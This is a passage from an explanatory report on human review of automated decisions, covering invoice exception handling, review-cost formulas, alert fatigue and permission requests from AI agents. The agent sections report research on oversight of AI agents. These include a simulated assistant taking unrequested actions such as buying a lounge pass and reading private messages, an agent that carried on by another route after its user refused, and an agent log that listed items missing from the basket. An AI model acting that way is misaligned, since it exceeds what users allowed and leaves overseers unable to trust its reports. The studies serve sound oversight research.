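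In Solomon's experiment, people who had configured the software also agreed more strongly with statements such as that they understood why it made its suggestions (3.9 out of 5, against 3.4). Those who felt they understood the software were more likely to follow it, whatever the quality of its suggestions. Solomon measured only this feeling, not whether people could explain how the software worked. He also asked after the last round, so people may have said the software was clear because they had already decided to follow it. A firm could test whether configuring has taught its staff anything by asking them to predict what the software will do with ten new invoices.

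### Editing an AI agent's plan

Some AI agents write a plan before they act and let the user change it, which is a form of configuration for a single task. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether changing the plan helps people judge the agent. In a simulation, 248 online workers used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting alarms and booking a repair. The agent used GPT-3.5, an early model. Three of its plans were correct and three were flawed. Half the participants could edit the plans. In both this group and the rest, half could approve or change each action as the agent carried it out.

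Most people trusted the flawed plans. Among those who could not edit, between 79 and 97 per cent said a flawed plan would lead to a correct result, depending on the task and whether they could supervise the actions. Editing did not significantly improve people's judgement of any plan. Among those who could edit, no more than 27 per cent correctly judged a plan that started out flawed, either by distrusting it or by trusting it after fixing it.

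These figures make people look somewhat more gullible than they were. He and colleagues counted a plan as trustworthy only if it was perfect, but an imperfect plan could still work. The agent completed a credit card payment in 78 per cent of runs without human intervention, so it was not foolish to trust that plan.

Editing the plans fixed some errors and introduced others. In one task, the agent had to make two currency exchanges, but the plan put both in a single step and the agent could perform only one action per step. Without editing, the agent never completed both exchanges, but with editing it did so in 10 to 13 per cent of cases. In another task, the agent set alarms correctly for 89 to 95 per cent of participants who could not edit the plan, but for only 75 to 82 per cent of those who could. Most of that drop must have come from participants changing correct plans into wrong ones.

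Supervising the agent's actions helped in one task, planning a trip to Japan. The agent's plan was fine, but the agent often picked an itinerary that did not meet the request. It succeeded in 3 to 6 per cent of cases when it worked alone and in 22 to 23 per cent when people could step in, so most attempts still failed. An unsuitable itinerary is probably easier to recognise than a fault in a plan, because the user can compare it with the request.

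He et al. found no sign that editing a plan made people trust the agent more, which seems to go against customization bias. But their experiment did not directly test for this bias, because people who edited a plan then judged a different plan from the one everyone else judged.

Newer agents make fewer basic planning mistakes, but people still have trouble finding the mistakes that remain. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which users can edit the plan, take over the web browser and approve actions that are hard to reverse. In their first study, 12 employees of a large technology firm ran three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of day tickets, and the person and agent together got it wrong in ten of 12 attempts.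 They failed at a pizza order in one of nine. In that case, the agent's log listed three items but the basket contained two, and the participant believed the log.

In a later study, also with 12 people, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy was not meaningfully better, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The researchers also noticed that people who accepted a wrong answer often justified this by saying the agent's process had been reasonable. A user who has approved the plan has already decided that the process is reasonable, so approval could make this mistake more likely. This is a guess, because the studies did not compare people who had edited the plan with people who had not.

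### Would staff behave the same way?

Most of this evidence comes from people who had never used the system before and had at most a few dollars at stake. The technology employees were closer to business users, but they were doing tasks set by the researchers, not their own jobs. None of these experiments measured whether staff detect errors more or less often when they configured the system themselves than when a colleague did.

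Unlike Solomon's baseball participants, who had only the statistics on the screen, staff can look up the order or call the supplier. They also learn over time how well a rule works. In the exercise experiment, where people saw their scores, agreement among those with only their own list rose for several rounds and then gradually fell. The fall might mean that the bias fades with feedback, but it would be unwise to rely on that, because people who saw both lists followed the opposite pattern and ended up agreeing most.

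Having a stake in the outcome could make users more or less willing to find errors. A head of accounts who is answerable for losses has a good reason to look for them, but may be reluctant to find that a rule they wrote has been overpaying suppliers for a year. Solomon leaves open whether experienced users would correct for these biases or rely more on shortcuts.

Configuring a system may not help users judge it if they lack expertise. Solomon describes a 2003 study by Berner and colleagues in which doctors chose what to ask diagnostic software. Doctors who knew enough to ask good questions generally knew the diagnosis already. The others tended to use the software to confirm a first guess that was often wrong. Similarly, a manager who misunderstands a contract could write the misunderstanding into a rule, then approve the results because they look as expected.

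A firm could measure the effect on its own staff fairly cheaply. Two managers would each configure the software, then review the same set of past invoices, some with deliberately added errors. The firm would label half the results each manager saw as coming from that manager's own rules and half as coming from the colleague's. If both managers in fact saw the same results, any difference in what they accepted would come from whose rules they believed they were checking. The firm should tell them about the deception afterwards, as Solomon did with his participants.

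### Should a second person check?

The baseball experiment gives some support for having one person check what another has configured. People who received somebody else's settings were less inclined to accept the same advice. But they also rejected more of the good advice, so they were no better at telling good advice from poor. A second person may therefore be more suspicious of a system's advice without being better at judging it.

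Whether more suspicion is worthwhile depends on how common errors are. The table applies the 7-point difference to the invoice example from the first section. It assumes that a second person would question an extra 7 per cent of both the right and the wrong results, compared with the person who wrote the rules. Nobody has measured this for invoices.

| 1,000 invoices from | Wrong | Extra errors questioned | Extra correct invoices questioned |
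| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The flagged group | 250 | about 18 | about 53 |
| The straight-through group | about 17 | about 1 | about 69 |

For flagged invoices, the second person would raise three needless questions for each additional error they caught. That is probably worthwhile if an error costs hundreds of dollars and a question takes five minutes. For straight-through invoices, they would raise nearly 60 needless questions for each additional error caught, so the firm would do better to give them more information than to rely on their suspicion.

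If the second person reads the rules first, they may accept results because they match the rules, as both groups did in the baseball experiment. It is safer for them to decide a few dozen invoices from the orders, contracts and receiving records before seeing the rules or the software's decisions. The person who wrote the rules can then help explain each disagreement, since they know what the rules were meant to achieve. For the chair invoice, the second person would probably have approved the $30 freight charge after reading the contract, and the rule writer could then have explained that the 2 per cent limit was never meant to block it.

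## Sending exceptions to people and deciding them

The chair invoice became an exception because it broke a rule about amounts. Other cases stop because a fact is missing, a program has crashed or an AI agent needs permission for its next step, and these need different responses. A firm also has to decide how many cases to stop, because review costs money and people who look at too many harmless cases begin to miss the harmful ones.

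### What stops a case

Most exceptions in an accounts department have one of six triggers. The examples in the table are invented.

| Trigger | Example | What the person has to supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broken rule | An invoice exceeds its order by more than 2 per cent | A judgement on whether the rule fits this case |
| Missing or unclear data | An invoice has no order number | The missing fact |
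| Technical failure | The accounting system does not respond | Often nothing except another attempt |
| Low confidence | The software puts the chance that it misread the total at 15 per cent | A look at the original document |
| High amount | An invoice is for more than $50,000 | A check in proportion to the possible loss |
| Request for permission | An agent wants to email a supplier | Consent to that action |

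Kognitos' *Exception Handling* describes an invoice that gives its total in a note at the bottom instead of the usual field. The software prompts a person to confirm the amount. In another example, a contract contains a termination penalty above $10,000, and company policy requires a legal review. More accurate software would reduce exceptions like the first but not the second, because the firm wants a person to decide even if the software has read the contract perfectly.

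*Workflow Exception Patterns*, by Russell, van der Aalst and ter Hofstede, adds triggers from outside the case, such as a missed deadline, an absent employee or an event elsewhere in the business. It assumes that the system can detect every exception as soon as it occurs, so it leaves out silent errors.

A firm also needs to send technical faults and business exceptions to different people, because a clerk can't repair a broken connection and a technician can't judge a freight charge. SAP, which makes business software, distinguishes system faults from business exceptions, which mostly result from wrong input.

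The error message may not make it obvious whether the document itself is at fault. *Enterprise Process Control Tower for IT-Led Improvement* (Puppala, 2026) gives the example of a document that the accounting system rejects only because the accounting period is closed. If many documents from one trading partner fail in the same way at once, the likely cause is the connection, not the documents. Clerks should then get one exception for the whole batch, since they would learn nothing new by opening each document.

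### Retrying, correcting, deciding and undoing

Retrying a failed step makes sense when the fault is temporary, such as a system being down for maintenance. It is useless if the input is wrong, and it can be dangerous if the first attempt partly succeeded. For example, if the connection fails just after the bank accepts a payment, a retry may pay the supplier twice, so someone has to check with the bank first. For steps that a firm does not want to retry, UiPath's *Maestro user guide* describes a setup that sends a failed invoice posting straight to a person for manual entry.

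Correcting the data works when a fact is missing or wrong. The correction should be made where the mistake is. If a buyer typed the wrong price into the order, changing the price on the exception screen would let the current invoice through, but the next invoice for the same order would stop again.

Sometimes the data is right but the rule doesn't fit, as with the chairs, and the clerk has to decide by hand. Such decisions take the most knowledge of the business and put the case outside the usual checks, as happened with the $81 trillion entry at Citigroup.

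A clerk who lacks the information or authority to decide a case should escalate it to someone who has it. Escalation adds a delay, so each request needs a deadline and a named person to handle it. If a request goes to "the manager" while the manager is on holiday, someone has to handle the stalled request as a second exception.

Cancelling is right when the case should not continue, for example because the supplier sent the invoice to the wrong firm. The difficulty is dealing with steps that have already taken effect. A rollback restores an earlier state, for example by deleting a payment that is still waiting for release. Once the money has left the bank, the firm can only compensate for the payment by asking for a refund or a credit note. Russell and colleagues therefore divide exception handling into decisions about the failed step, the rest of the case and any effects that need repair.

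They also list the option of marking a step as complete without finishing it. This deserves caution because all later steps then run as usual. A clerk who marks "goods received" as complete to clear a stuck case may release payment for goods that never arrived.

### What the reviewer needs to see

For the chair invoice, a reviewer needs to see why it stopped ("$30 above the order, limit $20"), along with the invoice, the order, the receiving record and the freight clause in the contract. The effect of each button should also be clear, because "Approve" could pay only this invoice or also create a rule for later ones.

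Many systems show much less. Puppala notes that the status text on a failed document is precise but means little to the business analyst who owns the process, and proposes translating it into business language with a suggested action. Approval requests from AI agents have the same problem. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the raw command is enough for technical users to judge a request, but typically not for other people. Even programmers can struggle. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents with agents, and in 31 of them the approval request had not told the user enough. Some requests named a short, routine-looking command that ran a script, without showing what the script would do.

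*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before making their own. For exceptions that need judgement, the screen could show the documents first and the software's proposal afterwards, much as the Douglas County teams discussed a family before looking at its score. This takes longer, so it makes little sense for simple exceptions such as a missing order number.

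People may dismiss a useful alert if it arrives at the wrong time. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another purpose. One wanted a single message when all of a patient's blood tests were back. An accounts clerk would probably also do better with a list of exceptions at a set time than with a pop-up for each one.

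### When review is worth its cost

Every review costs something, so a firm needs a review threshold. It can calculate one from six quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the result is wrong
- *d*, the reviewer's detection rate
- *L*, the loss from an error that nobody fixes
- *f*, the chance that the reviewer changes a right result to a wrong one (a wrong correction)
- *H*, the cost of a wrong correction
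- *c*, the cost of the review itself

The result is wrong with probability *p*, and the reviewer then prevents the loss with probability *d*. This gives an expected benefit of *pdL*. The result is right with probability 1 − *p*, and the reviewer then does damage with probability *f*, at an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*fH*. Review pays if

*pdL* − (1 − *p*)*fH* > *c*

Solving for *p* gives the break-even chance of error:

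*p* = (*c* + *fH*) / (*dL* + *fH*)

Suppose an uncorrected error costs $200, a wrong correction costs $50, and a review costs $4. Reviewers catch 80 per cent of errors and wrongly change 2 per cent of correct invoices. Review then breaks even when the chance that an invoice is wrong is (4 + 1) / (160 + 1), or about 3.1 per cent. In the invoice department from the first section, a quarter of the flagged invoices were wrong, so they were well worth reviewing. Only one in 60 straight-through invoices was wrong. Reviewing one of these would cost $4 and save about $1.70 on average.

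The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Break-even chance of error |
| --- | --- |
| Original figures | 3.1% |
| Detection rate of 0.4 instead of 0.8 | 6.2% |
| Wrong corrections to 10 per cent of correct invoices | 5.5% |
| Review costs $10 | 6.8% |
| An error costs $20,000 | 0.03% |

The last row shows why firms stop large payments even when nothing looks wrong. A limit such as $50,000 is a crude version of the formula because it ignores the chance of error.

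The second row also implies that worse reviewers should get fewer cases. If an invoice has a 5 per cent chance of error and a review costs $4, a reviewer who recognises 80 per cent of errors produces an expected benefit of $7.05. A reviewer who recognises 40 per cent produces only $3.05, so the firm loses money on the review. Managers may be tempted to compensate for weak reviewers by sending more cases to review.

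The same holds for errors that are hard to recognise. At the detection rates Beck and colleagues measured, the break-even point would be 3.2 per cent for figures from the wrong cell and 7.9 per cent for figures that broke a rule. Before accepting figures that break a rule, a firm should try to raise the detection rate by showing better evidence or choosing a reviewer who knows the rule. Raising the rate from 0.4 to 0.8 would be worthwhile even if each review then cost $6, because the break-even point would still fall from 6.2 to 4.3 per cent.

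When reviewers don't have time for every case above the threshold, the firm should start with the cases where review gains the most, rather than those that arrived first. For example, reviewers should check an invoice with a 2 per cent chance of a $5,000 error before one with a 10 per cent chance of a $200 error, because the review gains about $79 before costs, compared with about $15 for the other invoice.

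### Why more review can fix fewer errors

The formula treats the detection rate as fixed, but the rate tends to fall as the queue grows. Suppose the invoice department lowers its threshold and sends reviewers another 1,000 invoices, 50 of them wrong. Their error rate of 5 per cent is above the break-even point of 3.1 per cent. Reviewers now see 300 errors instead of 250. If they still recognise 80 per cent, they fix 240 instead of 200. But if the longer queue lowers their detection rate to 65 per cent, they fix only 195. The firm would then pay for twice as many reviews and end up with more errors, as it would at any detection rate below two-thirds.

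We can expect some decline for several reasons. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes overload, when people have too much to sort through, from desensitisation, when they have seen the same alert too often. A lower threshold also fills the queue with correct cases, so errors make up a smaller share of it and are easier to miss, as with the breast X-rays.

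The most direct evidence on approval requests comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code, the company's AI agent for programming. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

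Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers. The testers also knew they were in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose. Anthropic published the result while announcing an automatic replacement for these requests, so it stood to benefit from a low figure. Even so, a rate this low is a concern. With the other figures from the invoice example, a detection rate of 13.6 per cent would make review worthwhile only if almost 18 per cent of requests were wrong.

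*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates how reviewer fatigue would affect the threshold. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20 per cent. The software sends this reviewer the riskiest of 125 actions by an AI agent, most of which are dangerous or need approval.

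| Reviews before fatigue begins | Share of actions to review for the best result | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the reviewer sees everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, so the result follows almost directly from the assumption. The simulation is useful for showing that the best threshold depends on how much attention reviewers have, and that reviewing everything can be the worse policy.

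If fatigue follows a predictable course, software can take it into account. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that routes cases according to how hard they are and how many the person has already handled. With the same share of cases sent to people, it made more correct decisions than systems that treat the person's ability as fixed. These people were simulated too. Their accuracy rose during a short warm-up before it fell, which is probably more realistic than Turan's assumption that people start with perfect accuracy.

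When the queue is long, time spent on one review also delays more cases. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that reviews AI drafts, some of which come back as extra work because the team missed an error. Average waiting time in the model is proportional to *u* / (1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of the team's capacity in use. This factor is 4 when the team is 80 per cent busy and 19 when it is 95 per cent busy. The added delay raises *c* in the formula above, so it is rational for busy reviewers to check fewer drafts and to check them less thoroughly.

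Their model also shows when automation fails to relieve an overloaded team. Suppose a case takes ten minutes to handle by hand and four minutes to review when the AI handles it, but one reviewed case in ten comes back and needs another 70 minutes. The average is then 4 + 7 = 11 minutes per case, so the team falls further behind even though nine cases in ten go faster.

### False alarms

Designers of warning systems usually worry most about missing a real problem. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that they therefore set alarm thresholds very low, so most alarms are false. People then respond more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect.

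Hospitals have the longest experience with sending exceptions to people. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty found mostly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. In some hospitals, staff ignored alarms or deliberately switched them off.

False alarms can cancel the benefit of software that finds every problem. *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* compared, in about 3,000 patients, two products that mark possible growths on the screen during a bowel examination. Both products detected every growth when tested alone. Only the one with few false alarms (0.6 per cent) significantly improved what doctors found, compared with doctors working without such software. False alarms probably explain the difference, but the products may also have differed in other ways.

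Several checks that each flag a manageable number of cases can also flag too many in total. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* simulated separate warnings for nine symptoms, each set to appear before 10 per cent of treatments. At least one appeared before 35.7 per cent. When a single risk threshold was applied to all symptoms to bring the total down to 10 per cent, the system never warned about nausea or anxiety. An invoice system with separate checks for price, tax, duplicates and bank details likewise needs a limit on the whole queue. Ranking invoices by expected loss would be better than ranking them by the probability of a problem alone, since a changed bank account may be unlikely to mean fraud but expensive if it does.

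A firm can track a simple measure, the number of cases people have to examine for each real problem. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* recommends this measure for hospital alerts.

No single alert threshold suits everybody. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, asked 47 people, mostly students, to correct texts with a simulated spell-checker. One setting was more sensitive than the other, so it missed fewer mistakes but highlighted more correct words. The two settings made the same total number of errors. On easy texts, the better editors left 30 per cent fewer errors with the more sensitive setting, while the weaker ones did better with fewer alerts.

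This agrees with the idea that better reviewers should get more cases, but on difficult texts the weaker editors did better with more alerts, while the number of alerts made almost no difference to the better editors. Perhaps the weaker editors needed help noticing the difficult words. Whatever the reason, a firm can't derive the right threshold for each person from the formula alone.

The choice of threshold can't be left to users either. Of the 35 participants who preferred one setting, no clear majority chose the one where they had made fewer errors. Gadala and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people adjusted a threshold in the wrong direction about 30 per cent of the time. Testing two thresholds on invoices with known errors would be a better guide than asking clerks which they prefer.

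### When the software's confidence is wrong

The formula requires the real chance of error, but the firm has only the software's estimate. The software's estimates are well calibrated if they match actual error rates. For example, about 5 per cent of the invoices given a 5 per cent chance of error should be wrong.

Suppose the software estimates a 2 per cent chance of error for each of 1,000 invoices, but 10 per cent are wrong. If the firm reviews only invoices with an estimate above 3.1 per cent, nobody checks these, and the 100 errors cost $20,000. Reviewing them all would have prevented 80 errors, worth $16,000, for $4,000 in review costs and about $900 in wrong corrections. The firm therefore loses $11,100 that correct estimates would have saved. Now suppose the software estimates a 5 per cent chance of error for each of another 1,000 invoices, but only 1 per cent are wrong. Reviewers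 check them all and find eight errors, which leaves the firm $3,390 worse off than if it had paid them without review.

Sending low-confidence cases to a person may catch few of an AI model's mistakes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested software that controls AI agents. A language model sorted the tools that agents use by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. If a user had forbidden one type of action, the model's mistakes would have let through 14 per cent of the tools that should have been blocked. Sending low-confidence cases to a person reduced this only to 11 per cent, and unnecessary interruptions rose from 4 to 7 per cent. The model had been confident about most of its mistakes, and only three of 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold. Yan chose many of the tools because they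 were ambiguous or risky, so the error rates would probably be lower in ordinary use.

To check calibration, a firm groups past cases by their estimated chance of error and counts how many in each group were wrong. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) advises firms to do this before choosing a threshold. Its method assumes that the estimates are calibrated and that reviewers never make mistakes, so its thresholds will be too low wherever reviewers miss errors.

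The check also has to include invoices that the software processed without sending them to a person, or the firm will learn only about those it flagged. The check needs repeating because the software's reliability can change. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models systems whose reliability drifts, which in an accounts department could happen when a large supplier redesigns its invoices. The software may misread the new layout but give the same confidence scores as before.

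### Approving an AI agent's requests

An AI agent can produce far more exceptions than a payment rule, because it may ask before every step. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes checkpoints where an agent pauses for permission, clarification or other input. An agent that is missing an order number can't continue until someone supplies it, but a person can grant permission without reading the request.

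Many approvals are probably reflexes, judging by usage data from 2026 and the testers who accepted dangerous commands. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence, since most requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents, so they are willing to say no when a request gives them something to think about.

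Many users avoid the requests. By Anthropic's count, 62 per cent have at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start without any permission checks. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 incidents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, because it may come from habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the work. Refusing doesn't always help, as one practitioner found when they turned down several requests and the agent carried on with a different approach.

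All these users write software. Yan's study is more relevant to end users because it excluded people who work in the software industry. Its 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through one day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the task required, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Every request described the action in plain language, including the amount or recipient.

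| How permission worked | Requests per person | Unrequested actions that went ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The participant decided on every action | 18 | 40% |
| A model allowed some actions and passed on the rest | 10 | 46% |
| The participant's own rules allowed, blocked or passed on actions | 10.9 | 60% |

The model in the second group passed all seven unrequested actions to the participant, who approved almost half of them. Good routing and plain wording were evidently not enough to prevent these approvals.

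The third group's results are more surprising, since these participants had set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. For 114 of 140 rules they chose "ask me", which postponed the decision. When the assistant then asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent in the first group. Part of that gap arises because the most cautious people had already blocked some actions with a "never" rule, so they weren't asked about them. But the table counts those blocked actions too, and the third group still let the most unrequested actions through. Setting the rules may have made people less critical, as in the baseball experiment, but the designs differed in too many ways to tell.

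Not every unrequested action was a mistake. Most people in every group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and some may have been glad of it. The participants had no real money or messages at risk, and Yan added some people to the third group after random assignment had ended. The difference between the third group and the first is large enough to take seriously (20 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8 to 32), but the difference between the third and the second could be due to chance.

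Asking people less often is one way to get more careful answers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites a report by Anthropic that requests fell by 84 per cent when Claude Code could act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little harm. Another way is to have a second model review each action. Anthropic's version blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a similar reviewer at Cursor, a programming software company. It explains each blocked action to the agent, which often then finds a safer way. Users are interrupted in only about 7 per cent of conversations.

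These figures come from the companies that make the products. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) argues that such reviewers often give users little or no control over what gets through, so people must choose between too many requests and a process they can't see into. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

An accounts department can avoid some of this choice, because most of an agent's steps there are easy to reverse. The agent could read invoices, compare them with orders and prepare payments without asking. It would need permission only before sending money or a message outside the firm, and each request could show the supplier, amount, bank account and supporting order for a clerk to check. The clerk might see ten such requests a day instead of several hundred.

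## Checking the cases that raised no exception

Asking people less often may make their answers more careful, but it also lets more cases through unseen. The cases people do see are a poor guide to the rest. In the invoice example, one in four flagged invoices was wrong, compared with one in 60 of the 9,000 others, and nobody could have worked out the second rate from the first.

A queue can look better while the process gets worse. The higher matching limit in the earlier replay would have shortened the queue but let 30 more errors through. A manager who watched only the queue would see less work and fewer corrections, just as they would if the software had improved.

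### Complaints and independent records

Counting complaints is the easiest way to learn about silent errors, because suppliers and customers keep their own records and have a reason to check them. They report errors selectively, though. A supplier who gets $900 instead of $1,000 will call, but one who gets $1,100 may not notice or may keep quiet.

Suppose 100 of the 150 silent errors are overpayments and 50 are underpayments. If suppliers report 40 of the underpayments and five of the overpayments, the firm will conclude that its software is too strict, even though it overpays twice as often as it underpays. Complaints also come only after the firm has paid.

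Comparing invoices with an independent record is more systematic, because software can check all 9,000 and turn every mismatch into an exception. The record must not come from the data used to make the original decision. For example, the price list in the contract can reveal a wrong price in the order, and a supplier's monthly statement can reveal an invoice the firm has paid twice.

The same applies to delivery records. In its guide *Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000), GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, expected fully automated systems to match every order, delivery and invoice. Agencies would then need samples only to monitor the system, for example by checking that another source supports the electronic delivery record. This check matters because the three records can match even if somebody recorded twelve chairs as delivered without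 counting them.

Comparing two records finds only the errors that make them differ. If a supplier charges freight twice, its statement will probably show the same double charge, so a person still has to look at some of the invoices.

### How many invoices to sample

US federal agencies began sampling invoices in the 1960s to save money, according to the GAO. They examined a random selection of invoices below a limit, which was $2,500 in 2000. In a simple random sample, every invoice has the same chance of selection. The first 200 invoices of the month are not a random sample, because they would never include suppliers who bill at the end of the month.

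If a share *r* of the invoices is wrong and reviewers recognise a share *d* of the errors they see, the chance that they recognise at least one error in a sample of *n* invoices is about

1 − (1 − *rd*)^*n*

For the straight-through invoices, *r* is 150/9,000, or 1/60. The table shows how many invoices the firm has to sample for a 95 per cent chance.

| Detection rate | Invoices needed to recognise at least one error |
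| --- | --- |
| 100% | 179 |
| 80% | 224 |
| 40% | 448 |
| 8% | 2,246 |

The first row also gives the sample size needed for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error, whether or not anybody recognises it. The 40 per cent is close to the average for silent errors in the coding experiment, and the 8 per cent is the rate for its hardest error. If a firm's silent errors are that subtle, it would have to check a quarter of its straight-through invoices to be fairly sure of recognising one.

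Finding one silent error shows that such errors exist, but not how many there are. Estimating the number takes a larger sample. If reviewers who make no mistakes find ten errors in 600 invoices, the best estimate for the month is 150, but the result is consistent with anything from about 70 to 275.

This uncertainty depends mainly on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of invoices, so sampling suits very large operations. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare (public health insurance for older people), samples about 37,500 claims in each reporting period. It samples different groups of claims separately so that it can also calculate error rates for individual services and contractors. An independent reviewer then uses medical records from the doctor or hospital to check whether Medicare paid each claim correctly under its rules.

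CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) reports the resulting estimate that 6.55 per cent of that year's payments in traditional Medicare, or $28.83 billion, were improper. An improper payment may still have been correct. Across the agency's programmes, most improper payments were counted as such because documents were missing and the reviewer couldn't tell whether the payment was right. A firm that samples invoices should count such cases separately, because it would fix a missing delivery note with better filing and a wrong price with a better rule.

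Sampling leaves most errors in place, so a firm has to decide whether it is enough. Under the GAO's test, sampling saves money if the cost of checking the sample plus the expected losses on the unchecked invoices is less than the cost of checking every invoice. At $4 a review, checking all 9,000 invoices would cost $36,000. Checking a sample of 448 would cost about $1,800, and the other 8,552 would contain about 143 errors, which would cost about $28,500 at $200 each. Sampling would therefore cost about $30,300 in total, or $5,700 less than checking every invoice.

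Straight-through processing would no longer be the better option if more than 2 per cent of the invoices it handled were wrong. This limit assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. With the reviewers from the previous section, it rises to the 3.1 per cent calculated there. Checking a sample of invoices can show a firm that its error rate is above the limit. The GAO describes an agency that paid some invoices before confirming delivery. Over five months, inspectors found incorrect or missing support for 10 per cent of them. The GAO advised the agency not to rely on sampling if it considered that rate too high.

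### Looking harder where errors are likely

Most of the invoices in a random sample are almost certainly fine, so the firm can find more errors by sampling heavily where it expects them. The GAO wanted agencies to examine invoices in proportion to the risk, and suggested that they check delivery before paying new suppliers and those that had abused early payment.

The risk also depends on whether the firm can get its money back. In a decision on utility bills, the GAO gave weight to the government's ability to deduct any overcharge from later bills. The plan initially assumed an error rate of 5 per cent, to be corrected once sample results were available.

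Suppose 900 of the 9,000 invoices come from new suppliers or have an unfamiliar layout, and these 900 contain 60 of the 150 errors. The firm checks 448 invoices but takes 300 of them from this group.

| Group | Invoices | Errors | Sampled | Errors expected in the sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New supplier or layout | 900 | 60 | 300 | 20 |
| All others | 8,100 | 90 | 148 | 1.6 |
| Total | 9,000 | 150 | 448 | 21.6 |

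A simple random sample of the same size would contain only seven or eight errors. But scaling up the combined result would give about 435 silent errors in the month instead of 150, so the firm has to estimate each group separately and add the two numbers. The estimate for the larger group is also imprecise, since each error found in that part of the sample adds about 55 to the total.

Dropping the larger group altogether to save effort would be a mistake. The weights are based on what the firm already suspects, and only the random part of the sample can reveal a kind of error that nobody thought of.

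### What a clean sample means

Suppose reviewers check a random sample of 179 invoices and report no errors. The software may be very good, or the reviewers may have missed errors. If there are 150 silent errors among all the invoices and reviewers recognise 40 per cent of the errors they see, they will still report no errors 30 per cent of the time, or 79 per cent of the time if they recognise only 8 per cent.

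The firm can't tell these situations apart by asking reviewers how sure they are, as the coding experiment showed. Timing the reviewers doesn't help much either. In Beck and colleagues' experiment with figures from company reports, participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a figure whether they judged it correctly or not.

The firm can measure the reviewers' detection rate directly by mixing, say, 20 invoices with known errors into the sample and counting how many the reviewers report. If they find 18, their detection rate is about 90 per cent, and the clean sample makes it unlikely that the month's straight-through invoices contain more than about 166 errors. If they find only eight, that limit rises to 373.

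When reviewers find real errors, they can also use the measured detection rate to estimate the total. If they find three in a sample of 448 and their detection rate is 40 per cent, the sample probably contained 3 ÷ 0.4 = 7.5 errors, which suggests about 150 among all 9,000 invoices. These figures are rough because 20 seeds are too few to measure the rate precisely. Someone who finds eight of 20 could have a true detection rate between 19 and 64 per cent.

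Another method is to have a second person recheck part of the sample. *Double Checking for Two Error Types* combines the results of an auditor who can make mistakes with those of a second auditor assumed to make none. That assumption is hard to defend for subtle errors, which both people may miss. Errors are also so rare among straight-through invoices that 50 rechecked invoices would contain fewer than one error on average, so the recheck would reveal little about the first person's detection rate.

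### Seeded errors at airports

The idea of seeding errors predates the software it now tests. Schwaninger and Wales quote the psychologist Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to make radar operators and factory inspectors more efficient. Airports now routinely use software that inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of passengers' bags. As *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains, security staff would otherwise get little feedback on how well they detect threats, because real ones are so rare.

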